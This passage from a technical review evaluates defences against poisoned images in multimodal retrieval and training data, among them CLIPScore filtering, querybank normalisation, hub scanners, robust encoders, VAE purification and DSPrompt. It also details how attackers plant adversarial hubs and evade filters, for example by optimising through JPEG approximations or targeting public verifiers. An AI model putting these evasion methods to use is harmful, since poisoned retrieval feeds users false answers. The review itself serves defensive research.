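The strongest evidence for similarity filters comes from tests on training data. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on 19 attacks that poison the image-text pairs used to train a model. One of the filters, CLIPScore, removes pairs whose image and text have low CLIP similarity.

In six of the 19 attacks, CLIPScore removed between 93.7 and 100 percent of the poisoned pairs and less than 5 percent of the clean pairs each time. In the other 13, it removed between 0 and 26.3 percent of the poisoned pairs. Across all 19, it removed an average of 36.5 percent of the poisoned pairs and 4.6 percent of the clean ones. Removing 5 percent of the data at random would remove about 5 percent of the poison, so CLIPScore was barely better than chance against several attacks. It removed none of the poison from two attacks, Shadowcast and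 MP-Nav.

The paper's figures for BadCLIP, one of the six successes, are hard to reconcile. In the main comparison, CLIPScore removed 97.7 percent of BadCLIP's poisoned pairs. In a separate test of five attacks, including BadCLIP, a CLIP threshold set to reject 5 percent of clean pairs caught at most 13 percent of the poisoned pairs from any attack. The two tests may have used different versions of BadCLIP. The other five successes do not depend on this result.

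Removing most of the poison also doesn't always stop an attack. Against ToxicTextCLIP, CLIPScore removed 93.7 percent of the poisoned pairs and TraceGuard removed 91.3 percent. But when a model was trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attack succeeded 94.0 percent of the time, slightly more than the 93.1 percent without any filter. In a separate check, removing every poisoned pair reduced success to 1.55 percent. The same caution applies to a knowledge base, where a single remaining poisoned entry may be enough to produce a false answer.

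TraceGuard removed 98.4 percent of the poison on average, along with 5.4 percent of the clean pairs. It searches for patterns that many poisoned pairs share, such as a repeated phrase attached to very different pictures. A training attack usually needs this repetition to change what the model learns. An attacker who poisons a knowledge base may need only one entry per query, so TraceGuard is unlikely to work as well there. Even on training data, it missed the poison from the BadCLIP++ attack at all four poisoning rates tested below 5 percent. It also removed 5 to 10 percent of single-source collections that contained no poison.

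CLIPScore's successes are easiest to understand for attacks that, like the one by Carlini and Terzis, add images with plainly wrong captions, such as a dog captioned "an aeroplane". An unpoisoned CLIP model should give such a pair a low score, as it did when Freiberger and colleagues paired famous artworks with the wrong titles. The attacker cannot avoid the filter by correcting the caption, because the attack is meant to teach the model the false association.

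An attacker who poisons a knowledge base wants the poisoned image to score high, because the system returns only the entries with the highest scores. A poisoned image that matches the query badly does no harm even without a filter. The poisoned images that reach the user match it well, either because the attacker optimised their pixels or because they show the right subject with one false detail. A caption check can still catch careless attempts, such as a shoe advertisement captioned "the White House", but it gives little protection against an attacker who compares the image with its caption before uploading it.

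## Tests of scores that compare an image with competing concepts

None of the studies discussed here directly compared these scores with raw similarity as checks for poisoned images, so the evidence below is indirect. A direct test would plant poisoned images in a collection, check each retrieved image both by raw similarity and by its margin or softmax share, and count how many poisoned images each check accepted and how many correct images it rejected. Most of the evidence below measures how high planted entries rank in a search, or how well CLIP picks the right label for an image.

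### Re-ranking poisoned entries

*DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested two defences against three published attacks on systems that retrieve image-caption pairs. One adapts RoCLIP, a training method that matches each image with its most consistent caption, to re-rank the retrieved entries. RoCLIP compares an image with several texts, as a competing-concept score does, but those texts are captions, not alternatives to the user's query. The other defence, DSPrompt, retrains a small part of the retriever. The table shows how often a poisoned entry ranked first.

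| Attack | Test data | No defence | Caption re-ranking | DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye | Places365 | 82.3% | 25.8% | 6.7% |
| PoisonedEye | ImageNet | 71.4% | 57.6% | 4.4% |
| MM-PoisonRAG, one entry for all questions | WebQA | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.3% |
| Poisoned-MRAG | InfoSeek | 100% | 83.0% | 18.0% |

Caption re-ranking helped a lot in one of the four cases and much less in the others. Poisoned-MRAG gives each perturbed image a caption that fits it, so there is little inconsistency to detect, and a poisoned entry still reached the top three results for every InfoSeek question. The two results for PoisonedEye also differ widely, so a defence that works on one collection may do poorly on another.

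Reducing successful attacks did not always increase correct answers. On WebQA, re-ranking cut the share of questions that got the attacker's answer from 87 to 38 percent, but most of the questions that no longer got that answer still did not get the right one. The measure of how faithfully the answers matched those of an unpoisoned system rose only from 14.7 to 17.0 percent.

DSPrompt learns by comparing competing entries. It inserts a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, into every layer of both encoders and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For each training query $q$, an automated attacker perturbs an image and attaches a caption with a malicious instruction. Training then reduces

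$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d\in N}e^{s(q,d)/\tau}}$$

where $d^+$ is the correct entry and $N$ contains the poisoned entries and the correct entries for other queries. The fraction is the correct entry's softmax share. A second term keeps the entry fixed and compares its own query with other queries, which is the comparison that querybank normalisation makes. Liu, Lai and colleagues include this term to suppress hubs.

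The experiment is good evidence that competitors are useful in training, but it does not test whether a margin can verify an image, because the trained retriever ranks entries by cosine similarity alone. DSPrompt also did worse than caption re-ranking on WebQA, where its search results preserved 69.5 percent of the unpoisoned system's retrieval, compared with 74.7 percent for re-ranking.

The retriever scores each entry by adding its image vector to its caption vector, so these figures do not measure the image alone. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) studies polluted collections in which a system must decide whether to trust the text, the images, both or neither, and a single score for the whole entry is not enough to make that decision.

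### Querybank normalisation against planted hubs

Querybank normalisation is closer to a score based on competing concepts, because it compares an image's similarity to the user's query with its similarity to other queries. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their adversarial hubs in the MS COCO collection, using ImageBind as the encoder.

| Hub | Test captions | First, no defence | First, with defence | First ten, no defence | First ten, with defence |
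|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | All 25,000 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| One word | Captions with that word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| One cluster | Captions in that cluster | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |

The defence almost completely removed general hubs from the top of the results. Their median rank fell from 1 to about 700, and the share of captions for which the correct image came first rose from 10.9 to 49.7 percent. Searches of a collection with no planted hub also improved slightly, from 48.4 to 49.9 percent, probably because the defence pushed natural hubs down too.

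Hubs for one concept survived because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the queries they target differ from the typical queries in the bank. A denser bank could help in principle. Suppose the bank contained all 25 captions in one cluster, and a hub scored 0.45 with each of them. At $\beta=100$, the hub's share for any one caption would be 1/25, or 4 percent. A correct photograph that scored 0.30 with its own five captions and 0.25 with the other 20 would have a share of about 19 percent for each of its own, so it would rank above the hub. But the operator would need several queries on every topic an attacker might choose. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a representative bank could require millions or even billions.

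The defence can also make a topic hub harder to notice. It cut the number of captions for which a cluster-based hub ranked first from about 2,150 to about 25, the average size of a cluster. The hub still ranked first in nearly all the searches it was built to target, but in almost no others, so an operator who counts how often each image ranks first would see little unusual.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that compares each image only with its nearest queries in the bank. It runs more than 100 times faster than the full method, but general hubs reached the first ten results for 45.2 percent of captions, compared with 12.2 percent under the full method. With the variant, hubs ranked first for only 3.3 percent of captions, so a generator that receives several images is more likely to receive a hub than one that receives only the top result.

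Another approach is to compress, blur or otherwise alter images before encoding them, to disrupt the perturbation. In the same study, the share of ordinary searches that ranked the correct image first fell by an average of 14.1 percent across the models when images were altered this way. When the attacker included the same changes while optimising a hub, the hub still ranked first for 24.6 percent of captions with ImageBind. The hubs in the table were not optimised to evade querybank normalisation.

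### Scanning a collection for hubs

Before anyone searches, an operator can also look for hubs by running many queries and counting how often each entry comes up. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that does this. Like querybank normalisation, it compares each entry's results across many queries, but it uses ranks and counts instead of adjusting the similarity score.

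The scanner runs 10,000 queries, half of them vectors of random entries in the collection and half the centres of clusters of entries. For each query, it records the 20 closest entries, giving more weight to those ranked higher. It then measures how far each entry's weighted total lies above the median, in units of the typical deviation from the median. The mean and standard deviation would work less well because a few extreme hubs would inflate both. A second score measures how evenly an entry's appearances are spread over unrelated topics.

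On MS COCO, with ten general hubs planted among about 5,000 entries, the ten most suspicious entries included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. The results were the same on Food-101, a collection of food photographs. Reviewing 20 entries takes little work, so this is a practical defence against general hubs.

Habler and colleagues then planted ten hubs for particular topics, along with 15 harmless entries that came up for queries of all kinds. The harmless entries filled all ten places on the alert list, so a scan of the whole collection caught none of the planted hubs. A random planted hub still scored as more suspicious than a random clean entry 99.5 percent of the time. When the scanner used only queries from the targeted topic, it found all ten planted hubs.

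That last result depends on the operator scanning the right topic. The MS COCO test had 40 topics, so ten alerts for each could mean reviewing up to 400 entries, or 8 percent of the collection. A narrower topic is probably also easier to miss, because an attacker who targets a cluster of 25 captions may choose one that falls inside one of the scanner's much broader categories.

The researchers optimised the hubs in these tests directly as vectors, without making an image for each one. Real images can only approach the ideal direction, so image hubs may score lower and be harder to find. The researchers also ran the scanner on a million clean text passages. The top 0.1 percent scored 5 or more and no passage reached 10, while the planted hubs scored 13 to 17. But those hubs came from the smaller test collections, so the gap might be different if someone planted hubs among the million passages.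 Habler and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the scanner for future work.

### Softmax shares and negative labels

Researchers designed the softmax share and NegLabel to recognise unaltered images from outside a list of known classes, so good results on such images are weak evidence that these scores can detect poisoned ones. Fort's 2022 attack on CLIP is more relevant because it reversed the margin's ranking of known and outside images.

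His experiment used a margin, but the result has consequences for NegLabel too. Let $a$ be an image's highest cosine with a known class and $b$ its highest cosine with any of $M$ negative labels. The negative labels' terms add up to at most $M e^{b/\tau}$, so the NegLabel score satisfies

$$S(x)\ge\frac{1}{1+M e^{-(a-b)/\tau}}$$

With $M = 10{,}000$ negative labels and a temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, the score exceeds one half whenever the margin $a-b$ is above $\tau\ln M$, or about 0.092. At a margin of 0.14, the score is at least 0.99. A long list of labels therefore increases the margin an attacker needs by a limited amount, and an attacker who can reach that margin will also pass NegLabel.

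Several methods have built on these scores. Ansari and colleagues list LAPT, which tunes the wording of NegLabel's prompts, and AdaNeg, which adapts the method during use. Adapting to new data could help with unfamiliar images, but it may also let an attacker who uploads many images influence the score. NegPrompt learns negative prompts that mean the opposite of the known classes.

CLIPN instead adds a second text encoder for phrases such as "not containing a dog". Each concept can then be compared with its own negation, which avoids the difficulty of choosing a list of competitors. This could also reduce the risk of wrongly rejecting a genuine photograph of a dog and a cat, because "not containing a cat" should score low even though "a dog" scores high. An attacker could still optimise an image to score high for "a cat" and low for its negation, since both scores depend on the same image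 vector.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses several text prompts to detect perturbations made for other models. Two of the prompts clearly separated clean images from adversarial ones for most types of attack. The hardest attacks to detect were DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which make a very small change, just enough to alter a classification. An attacker who poisons a CLIP search has an additional advantage, because the attack and the detector may use the same encoder.

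### When CLIP chooses among 1,000 labels

Zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the best of several labels, is a competing-concept test with a margin threshold of zero. On ImageNet, the right label has to score higher than 999 others. If a small perturbation makes a wrong label score highest, the margin for that label is positive, and this test would accept the image for the wrong concept.

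*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with ordinary CLIP models and with robustly trained ones, whose image encoders were trained further on adversarial images. It used two standard attacks based on projected gradient descent, which could change each colour value by at most 2/255.

| Model | Ordinary, clean images | Ordinary, attacked | Robustly trained, clean images | Robustly trained, attacked |
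|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 48.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 41.8% |

Comparing an image with 999 competitors gave the ordinary models almost no protection, even though the attack could change each image by only an eighth of the limit that Zhang and colleagues used for their hubs. Using a larger model did not help. Robust training helped a lot and reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. After the attack, the smallest of the three models still assigned the right label to almost two thirds of the images it had classified correctly before.

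These attacks succeed if any wrong label scores highest. Someone poisoning a search needs one particular label to score highest, which is harder, so 0.0 percent accuracy does not prove that the attacker could have made every image match a chosen query. A wrong label might also lead by only 0.001, and a check that required a margin of 0.05 would reject that image. However, a poisoned image can carry a larger perturbation than these tests allowed, and robustly trained models would probably do worse against it.

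The robust image encoders come from a training method called FARE. If $g_0$ is the original image encoder and $g$ the new one, FARE minimises

$$\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert g_0(x_i)-g(x_i+\delta_i)\rVert^2$$

In FARE's training, an attack looks for the permitted change $\delta_i$ to each image $x_i$ that moves the image's vector furthest from its original position. Training then teaches the encoder, without using labels, to move the vector back. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to give the right label a high softmax share even after an attack. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, TeCoA generalises poorly to classification tasks outside its training data. FARE therefore looks like the better basis for a verifier, which needs new competitors for almost every query.

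Small edits to a text can also change its vector enough to affect search results. In a search test with 1,000 MS COCO queries, Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed one or two characters in each query to bring it closer to an unrelated text. With ordinary CLIP, the correct image came first for 49.1 percent of the unchanged queries, 37.3 percent after one change and 30.7 percent after two. With a model robustly trained on both images and text, the figures were 48.7, 45.1 and 40.2 percent. An attacker who can only upload images cannot change what the user types, but can influence the competing concepts if the operator takes them from the tags that people attach to their uploads.

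A defence can also treat a suspicious image without retraining the encoder. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses CLIP's own image encoder to compute a counterattack when an image arrives. The method relies on attacks on classification producing "falsely stable" images, meaning roughly that CLIP's output resists further change even though it is wrong. Across 16 datasets, it improved accuracy under attack more consistently than other defences applied at the same stage, with no noticeable loss on clean images. It would need a separate test on poisoned images, because poisoning moves an image towards a chosen text, while the attacks in these tests pushed images away from the right label.

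Words written in a picture can change the winning label without any computed perturbation. In OpenAI's example of a dog with dollar signs, "piggy bank" beat the labels for dogs, so adding "a dog" to the competitors would not have made the margin negative. A competitor that describes the alteration, such as "a dog with dollar signs drawn on it", might score higher, but the operator would have to expect that kind of alteration or use another model to read the writing first.

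### Finding one concept without another

*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) also uses CLIP to find images that show one thing and not another, but with no attacker involved. The study examines which parts of the brain respond to particular visual concepts. A region that responds to pictures of surfing might be responding to the water or to the person's pose, so the researchers needed pictures of beaches and waves with nobody surfing.

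The researchers searched a collection of photographs that volunteers had viewed in a brain scanner. They used a language model to generate competing concepts for each target, such as "beach" or "a man fishing" for "person surfing". They then used CLIP to retrieve the 100 images closest to the competing concept, and re-ranked those images from least to most similar to the target. This method works much like a margin, except that an image's exact similarity to "beach" no longer matters once it is among the first 100.

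After this ranking, the researchers used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can answer questions about pictures, to check separately that each selected image contained the competing concept and did not contain the target. They added these checks because many images retrieved by CLIP did not clearly show the intended concept, especially when the concept was complex or the photograph contained many objects. For many pairs of a target and a competing concept, few or no images passed both checks. The collection may have had no suitable photographs for some of those pairs.

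A separate comparison gives a rough idea of how much the checking helped. The researchers used CLIP to retrieve pictures of each target concept, found the brain regions that responded most strongly to them, and measured how much more strongly each region responded to the target than to its closest competitors. On measured brain responses, the average difference was 0.27 standard deviations without the checks and 0.41 when Qwen first removed pictures that did not clearly show the target. The improvement suggests that CLIP's selection contained enough unsuitable pictures to affect the results, even though nobody had planted misleading pictures.

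Qwen made mistakes too. The researchers also used it to check pictures they had generated to leave out the target concept. For broad targets such as "sky" and "reflection", some pictures that passed still contained large areas of sky, or reflections in water and glass.

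## Tests with an independent or robustly trained model

Most of the scores tested so far come from the same encoder the attacker is trying to fool. An operator could instead check what an image shows with an independent model, one that played no part in retrieval or in optimising the attack. Other defences make the encoder harder to fool, clean the image before encoding it, or decide which retrieved sources to trust.

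### Attacked photographs and images generated from their vectors

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with an outside classifier. They gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a random wrong label as a target, then changed the pixels by at most 16/255 to move the photograph's ImageBind vector towards that of the target text. The altered photographs had an average cosine of 0.96 with their targets, compared with 0.29 for genuine pairs, and ImageBind itself chose the target label every time.

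The researchers also gave the altered photographs to a separate image classifier. It chose the target label for 0 percent of them and the original label for 77 percent, down from 85 percent before the attack. But when an image generator made new pictures from the altered photographs' ImageBind vectors, the classifier chose the target label for 64 percent of those pictures, so the target concept was in the vectors. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, repeated the test on the published images and got 0 and 62 percent.

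A model that works from the attacked encoder's vectors therefore can't provide an independent check, so a captioning model used to check retrieved images needs its own image encoder. In another test, Zhang, Jha and colleagues altered thermal images to match the text "A criminal with a gun" and had a language model describe them from their ImageBind vectors. About two thirds of the descriptions mentioned something unsafe, compared with none for the original images.

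A second encoder may also be too similar to the first. Images optimised on OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer fooled ImageBind, which is built on the same kind of model, 100 percent of the time. They fooled AudioCLIP 1 percent of the time and OpenCLIP's ResNet never. When the researchers optimised images on both OpenCLIP models at once, the images fooled ImageBind 100 percent of the time and AudioCLIP 90 percent. (This was a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, and images did not transfer to the finished one.)

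Keeping the second encoder private does not fully prevent such attacks. The researchers attacked Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose internal details are secret, by optimising images on public models and then refining them with about 18,000 queries per image. Titan then assigned the target label to 42 percent of the images. The attack cost roughly one dollar per image.

### Measuring evidence of the target outside the encoder

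In an October 2026 preprint, Yang and Zhou asked whether a higher similarity in the attacked encoder predicts that an outside classifier will detect the target concept. Their main outside classifier is a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. It gives each image 1,000 numbers called logits, one per class, and a higher logit means stronger support for that class.

For a target class $a$ with logit $z_a$, they compute

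$$m_a=z_a-\log\left(\frac{1}{999}\sum_{c\ne a}e^{z_c}\right)$$

The subtracted term is the log-mean-exp of the other 999 classes. It lies between their average and their maximum, and a few strong competitors can dominate it. This is a competing-concept score like the margin and the softmax share, but the logits come from a model outside the attacked encoder. If $p_a$ is the judge's softmax share for the target, the formula is the same as

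$$m_a=\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}+\log 999$$

so $m_a$ has to reach about 6.9 before the target's share exceeds one half.

The next step is to subtract the score of the original photograph from that of the attacked one:

$$D_a=m_a(x_{\text{attacked}})-m_a(x_{\text{original}})$$

This difference can rise even if the attack adds nothing that resembles the target. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a logit of 15 for "dog" and 1 for every other class, including the target "teapot". The log-mean-exp of the classes other than "teapot" is about 8.1, so the teapot's score is −7.1. After the attack, "dog" falls to 12 and "teapot" rises to 3, while the other logits stay the same. The log-mean-exp is now about 5.1 and the teapot's score is −2.1, an increase of 5. But the score of any unrelated class, such as "violin", also rises, by 3, only because the dog became harder to recognise.

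Yang and Zhou correct for this by drawing 16 other classes at random, which they call shuffled targets, and subtracting their average increase:

$$S_a=D_a-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{a'}D_{a'}$$

In the example, this leaves $5-3=2$, which is how much the teapot's own logit rose. We call $S_a$ the evidence for the target. A score of 2 means the attack multiplied the target's odds relative to a typical other class by about $e^2$, or 7.4.

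The researchers blended photographs with real pictures of the target class to find out what evidence score a picture with real target content would get. The score rose steadily with the target's share of the blend. Before running the main tests, they set a reference level of 5.37 based on half-and-half blends. Half-and-half blends scored 5.71 on held-out images and 4.65 in a later replication, so the reference level is uncertain by roughly 15 percent.

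Reaching the reference level also does not mean that the judge reliably recognises the target. In the held-out test, half-and-half blending raised the share of images for which the target was among the judge's top five classes by only 32 percentage points. Yang and Zhou describe the level as a reproducible point of comparison and do not claim that images above it are useful to an attacker.

### High similarity with little evidence

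The attack raises an image's cosine with the target label and lowers its cosine with the true label, so it optimises something close to the margin inside the attacked encoder. Yang and Zhou ran it on ordinary CLIP and on robustly trained encoders, at three limits on the change to each colour value. The table shows their first comparison, with 300 image-target pairs in each row. FARE and TeCoA are the two robust training methods described in the previous section.

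| Encoder | Pixel limit | Similarity to target | Evidence | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 16/255 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 64/255 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.7% |
| FARE | 16/255 | 0.35 | 2.44 | 8.0% |
| FARE | 64/255 | 0.38 | 3.40 | 19.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.3% |
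| TeCoA | 16/255 | 0.28 | 3.16 | 12.3% |
| TeCoA | 64/255 | 0.32 | 5.24 | 29.3% |

At the largest limit, ordinary CLIP gave the attacked images a similarity of 0.49, well above the 0.3 typical of a correct photograph, but the evidence was only 0.79. For TeCoA, the similarity of the attacked images was lower, at 0.32, but the evidence was much higher, at 5.24. The attack on ordinary CLIP multiplied the odds of the target against a typical other class by about 2, and the attack on TeCoA multiplied them by about 190. Even a factor of 190 may not be enough for the judge to choose the target, since it would only raise odds of one in a million to about one in 5,000.

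No encoder's average reached the reference level of 5.37, though TeCoA came within 2.4 percent of it and exceeded the replicated level of 4.65. Yang and Zhou therefore leave open whether the strongest attacks make the target recognisable in practice. A limit of 64/255 is also unusually large, because it lets the attacker change each colour value by up to a quarter of its range. At a limit of 4/255, evidence was close to zero for every encoder, including the robustly trained ones.

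A second comparison added SigLIP and two more kinds of robust training, PMG and TRADES. At a limit of 64/255, the evidence score was 4.90 for PMG, 4.30 for TRADES and only 0.35 for SigLIP, about the same as for ordinary CLIP. The encoders ranked in the same order at the two larger limits when scored with a second model, a Vision Transformer trained on labelled pictures, so the result does not depend on the ResNet alone.

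Optimising the attack for longer usually raised similarity but not evidence. In a separate exploratory test at 64/255, ordinary CLIP's similarity was 0.49 under the standard attack and 0.63 after 100 steps of projected gradient descent, while evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61. With TeCoA, similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.45 and evidence fell from 5.02 to 4.59. The longer attack produced slightly more evidence only with TeCoA at 16/255. The standard attack also lowers the true label's similarity, which may partly explain why it usually left more evidence.

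### Similarity as a predictor for single images

Yang and Zhou also measured whether, within one encoder, the images with the largest gain in similarity contain the most evidence, which the averages do not show. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two quantities put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between −0.04 and 0.00 for ordinary CLIP and between 0.24 and 0.51 for the robustly trained encoders. With ordinary CLIP, an operator would therefore learn almost nothing about an attacked image's content from how much the attack raised its similarity. The increase is somewhat informative with a robustly trained encoder, but an image with a large increase can still contain little evidence.

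Similarity was also a poor guide when comparing different encoders. In the first comparison, the ranking by average similarity was the exact reverse of the ranking by evidence. Ordinary CLIP had the highest similarity and the least evidence, while TeCoA had the lowest similarity and the most evidence. The researchers predicted the same reversal across all six encoders, but the rank correlation was 0.03, and SigLIP had both the lowest similarity and the least evidence. This may be partly because encoders use different ranges of scores. SigLIP's score of 0.28 was the lowest of the six, but it is high for SigLIP, whose matching pairs usually score much lower than CLIP's.

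The study can't show that robust training causes the difference in evidence, because it compares finished models that may differ in other ways. Yang and Zhou could not confirm exactly how their copy of FARE was trained. Still, four robust methods gave similar results, and their advantage over ordinary CLIP at the two larger limits was statistically significant in all eight planned comparisons. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that small pixel changes have less effect on a robustly trained encoder, so the attacker has to add patterns that other models also associate with the target.

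### Using an outside judge for verification

Suppose an operator accepts an image only if the target is among the judge's five highest-ranked classes. At 16/255, this rule would reject about 99 percent of the table's images optimised against ordinary CLIP, 92 percent of those optimised against FARE and 88 percent of those optimised against TeCoA. The rule might rarely reject correct photographs, since the classifier that Zhang, Jha and colleagues used placed the true label in its top five for 99 percent of unaltered photographs. That figure is a rough guide to the false alarm rate, because it comes from a different classifier and only 100 photographs.

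An outside judge may therefore be most useful for a system that already uses ordinary CLIP. Switching to a robustly trained encoder would make retrieval harder to attack, as the zero-shot results in the previous section suggest, but the poisoned images that were still retrieved would contain more evidence of the target. Suppose, for example, that an attacker plants 100 images. With ordinary CLIP, all 100 might rank first for their queries, and the judge would accept one of them. With a robustly trained encoder, 10 might rank first, and the judge might accept one or two. If 50 ranked first, it might accept six. The share of top-ranked images accepted could be higher in practice, because in these encoders the images that gain the most similarity tend to contain more evidence of the target.

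Yang and Zhou did not measure which images a search would return, so their results don't show which choice is better. They also used a single dataset of ImageNet classes and one main attack objective. The judge covers only 1,000 classes. For a query such as "a red car parked beside a white van", the operator would need a model that can answer open questions about pictures, which the experiment did not test. A classifier would also accept a plausible image with a false detail, because the image shows the right subject.

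The attacker also did not try to fool the verifier, a ResNet-50. This is a public model, so an attacker who knows that the operator uses one can optimise an image to raise both its CLIP similarity and the ResNet-50's target logit. The figures above therefore describe an attacker who knows the retrieval encoder but not the verifier.

### Cleaning an image before encoding it

An operator can also compress or otherwise alter images before encoding them, as in the hub tests in the previous section. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut their attack's success rate on ImageBind from 100 to 5 percent. But when they included an approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, the success rate on compressed images rose to 88 percent. On AudioCLIP, compression cut the success rate from 100 to 27 percent, and including the approximation raised it to 94 percent.

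They also tested a detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself. Clean photographs should keep similar vectors when blurred or flipped, and in ImageBind their average cosine with the copies was 0.88. For attacked images it was only 0.37. For attacked images prepared to survive JPEG compression, it was 0.78, close enough to the clean images for the two ranges to overlap, even though the attacker had not designed them to evade this detector.

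Akbarian and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE) instead. It compresses an image into a compact code, adds some randomness and rebuilds the image from the code, which tends to remove small pixel changes. On the published attack images, this reduced the average cosine with the target from 0.72 to 0.12 and raised the cosine with the original photographs from 0.11 to 0.82. The VAE had little effect on clean photographs. Their vectors kept a cosine of 0.93 with the originals, and a separate classifier's accuracy fell from 85 to 84 percent.

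In the full version of the method, the VAE produces ten cleaned copies and the system takes a majority vote on their labels. When the researchers generated new pictures from the vectors of attacked photographs, the classifier chose the original label for 22 percent of the pictures with one copy and 43 percent with ten, about the same as the 42 percent without an attack or a defence. A search has no class labels to vote on, so an operator would have to combine the copies differently, perhaps by averaging their vectors.

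JPEG reduced the cosine with the target to 0.12 on the same images, just as the VAE did. More importantly, Akbarian and colleagues tested whether the VAE holds up against an attacker who prepares for it, by optimising images through the VAE for 3,000 steps. None reached their success threshold of 0.8, and most stayed below 0.19. The threshold was strict, because attacks on the undefended system had succeeded at an average cosine of 0.52, but 0.19 is also well below the 0.29 average for genuine pairs in ImageBind.

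This is stronger evidence than a test with unprepared images, but it covers only one way of attacking the VAE. The researchers explain that the VAE disrupts the gradients the attacker follows. An attack that estimates useful changes from repeated queries, or uses a smoother approximation of the VAE, might avoid this problem, much as the approximation of JPEG did.

### Retraining part of the encoder

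DSPrompt, the August 2026 defence from the previous section that reduced how often poisoned entries were retrieved first, changes the encoder. Liu, Lai and colleagues add a new set of trainable vectors at each layer to influence that layer's calculation. They add more vectors at later layers, where they expect a perturbation to have most of its effect on the match between image and text. The added vectors amount to less than 1 percent of the encoder's size.

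The training loss has a further term that penalises any movement of clean vectors:

$$\sum_{x}\lVert g(x)-g_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $g_0$ is the original encoder, $g$ is the changed one, and $x$ ranges over clean queries and their correct entries. Unlike FARE's loss, this term uses only clean items. The main loss handles poisoned entries through its comparison with them.

On a collection of places, poisoned and clean entries had almost the same average similarity to the query before the defence, at 0.68 and 0.67. The defence lowered these averages to 0.53 and 0.64. The share of questions that got the attacker's answer fell from 81.2 to 6.7 percent on this collection, and from 60 to 12 percent on the InfoSeek questions. Planting ten poisoned entries instead of one made almost no difference on the places collection.

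The defense's effect on clean retrieval varies across tests. Liu, Lai and colleagues measure it by adding up the original encoder's similarities for the three entries that the defended system returns, then dividing by the total for the three that the original system returns. The result was about 99 percent in both PoisonedEye tests and 93 percent on InfoSeek, compared with the 70 percent already mentioned for WebQA. The measure is lenient because even an irrelevant entry has some similarity to the query, which adds to the total. Average time per query rose from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds, compared with 11.1 seconds for caption re-ranking.

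DSPrompt was trained against poisoned images that were recomputed for the current encoder at every step. In the final tests, however, the researchers used poisoned images made by the procedures in the original attack papers. They adapted the PoisonedEye images to evade caption re-ranking, but did not optimise any attack against the finished DSPrompt encoder. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from changing the encoder, since perturbations computed for one model often fail on another. The tests do not show how well DSPrompt would resist an attacker who obtained the new weights and ran projected gradient descent directly against them.

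### Choosing which sources to trust

*Trust Before Fusion*, from July 2026, assumes that false material has already reached the generator. Its benchmark, QIMG-7, has 110 factual questions. Each comes with true or false text and an image that is either clean or altered in one of seven ways, such as a false caption or a misleading claim written in the picture. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how well trusted evidence supports it.

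The defence, called source-aware trust resolution, first generates one answer without retrieved material, one using only the retrieved text, and one using both the retrieved text and image. In the best version, a language model then rates the text's reliability and proposes which answer to use. If it rates the text as weak, conflicting or suspicious, the system returns the answer generated without retrieved material.

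The defence raised the average score from 0.490 to 0.751 when the text was false, but lowered it from 0.908 to 0.881 when the text was true. It also needs three more model calls than writing a single answer. When the text was false, answers written without any retrieved material scored 0.765, slightly better than the defence. The improvement came almost entirely from ignoring the evidence, which the system did in 98.9 percent of those cases. This works only when the generator can already answer correctly without the evidence.

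The experiment provides little evidence about verifying images. The model that chooses between the answers receives the image's caption and title but not its pixels, so an altered picture can affect the choice only through the answer written from it. When the text was true, image pollution changed average scores by at most 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. A simpler method that ignored images averaged 0.800 across true and false text, compared with 0.816 for the full method, a difference that was not statistically significant.

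Results also depended on the language model. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the defence lowered the score on false text from 0.376 to 0.255, apparently because the model judged reliability poorly. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the score on false text from 0.287 to 0.607, but lowered the score on true text from 0.845 to 0.611. The benchmark's false texts and images come from fixed procedures that were not designed to evade the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could write text that the model would rate as reliable.
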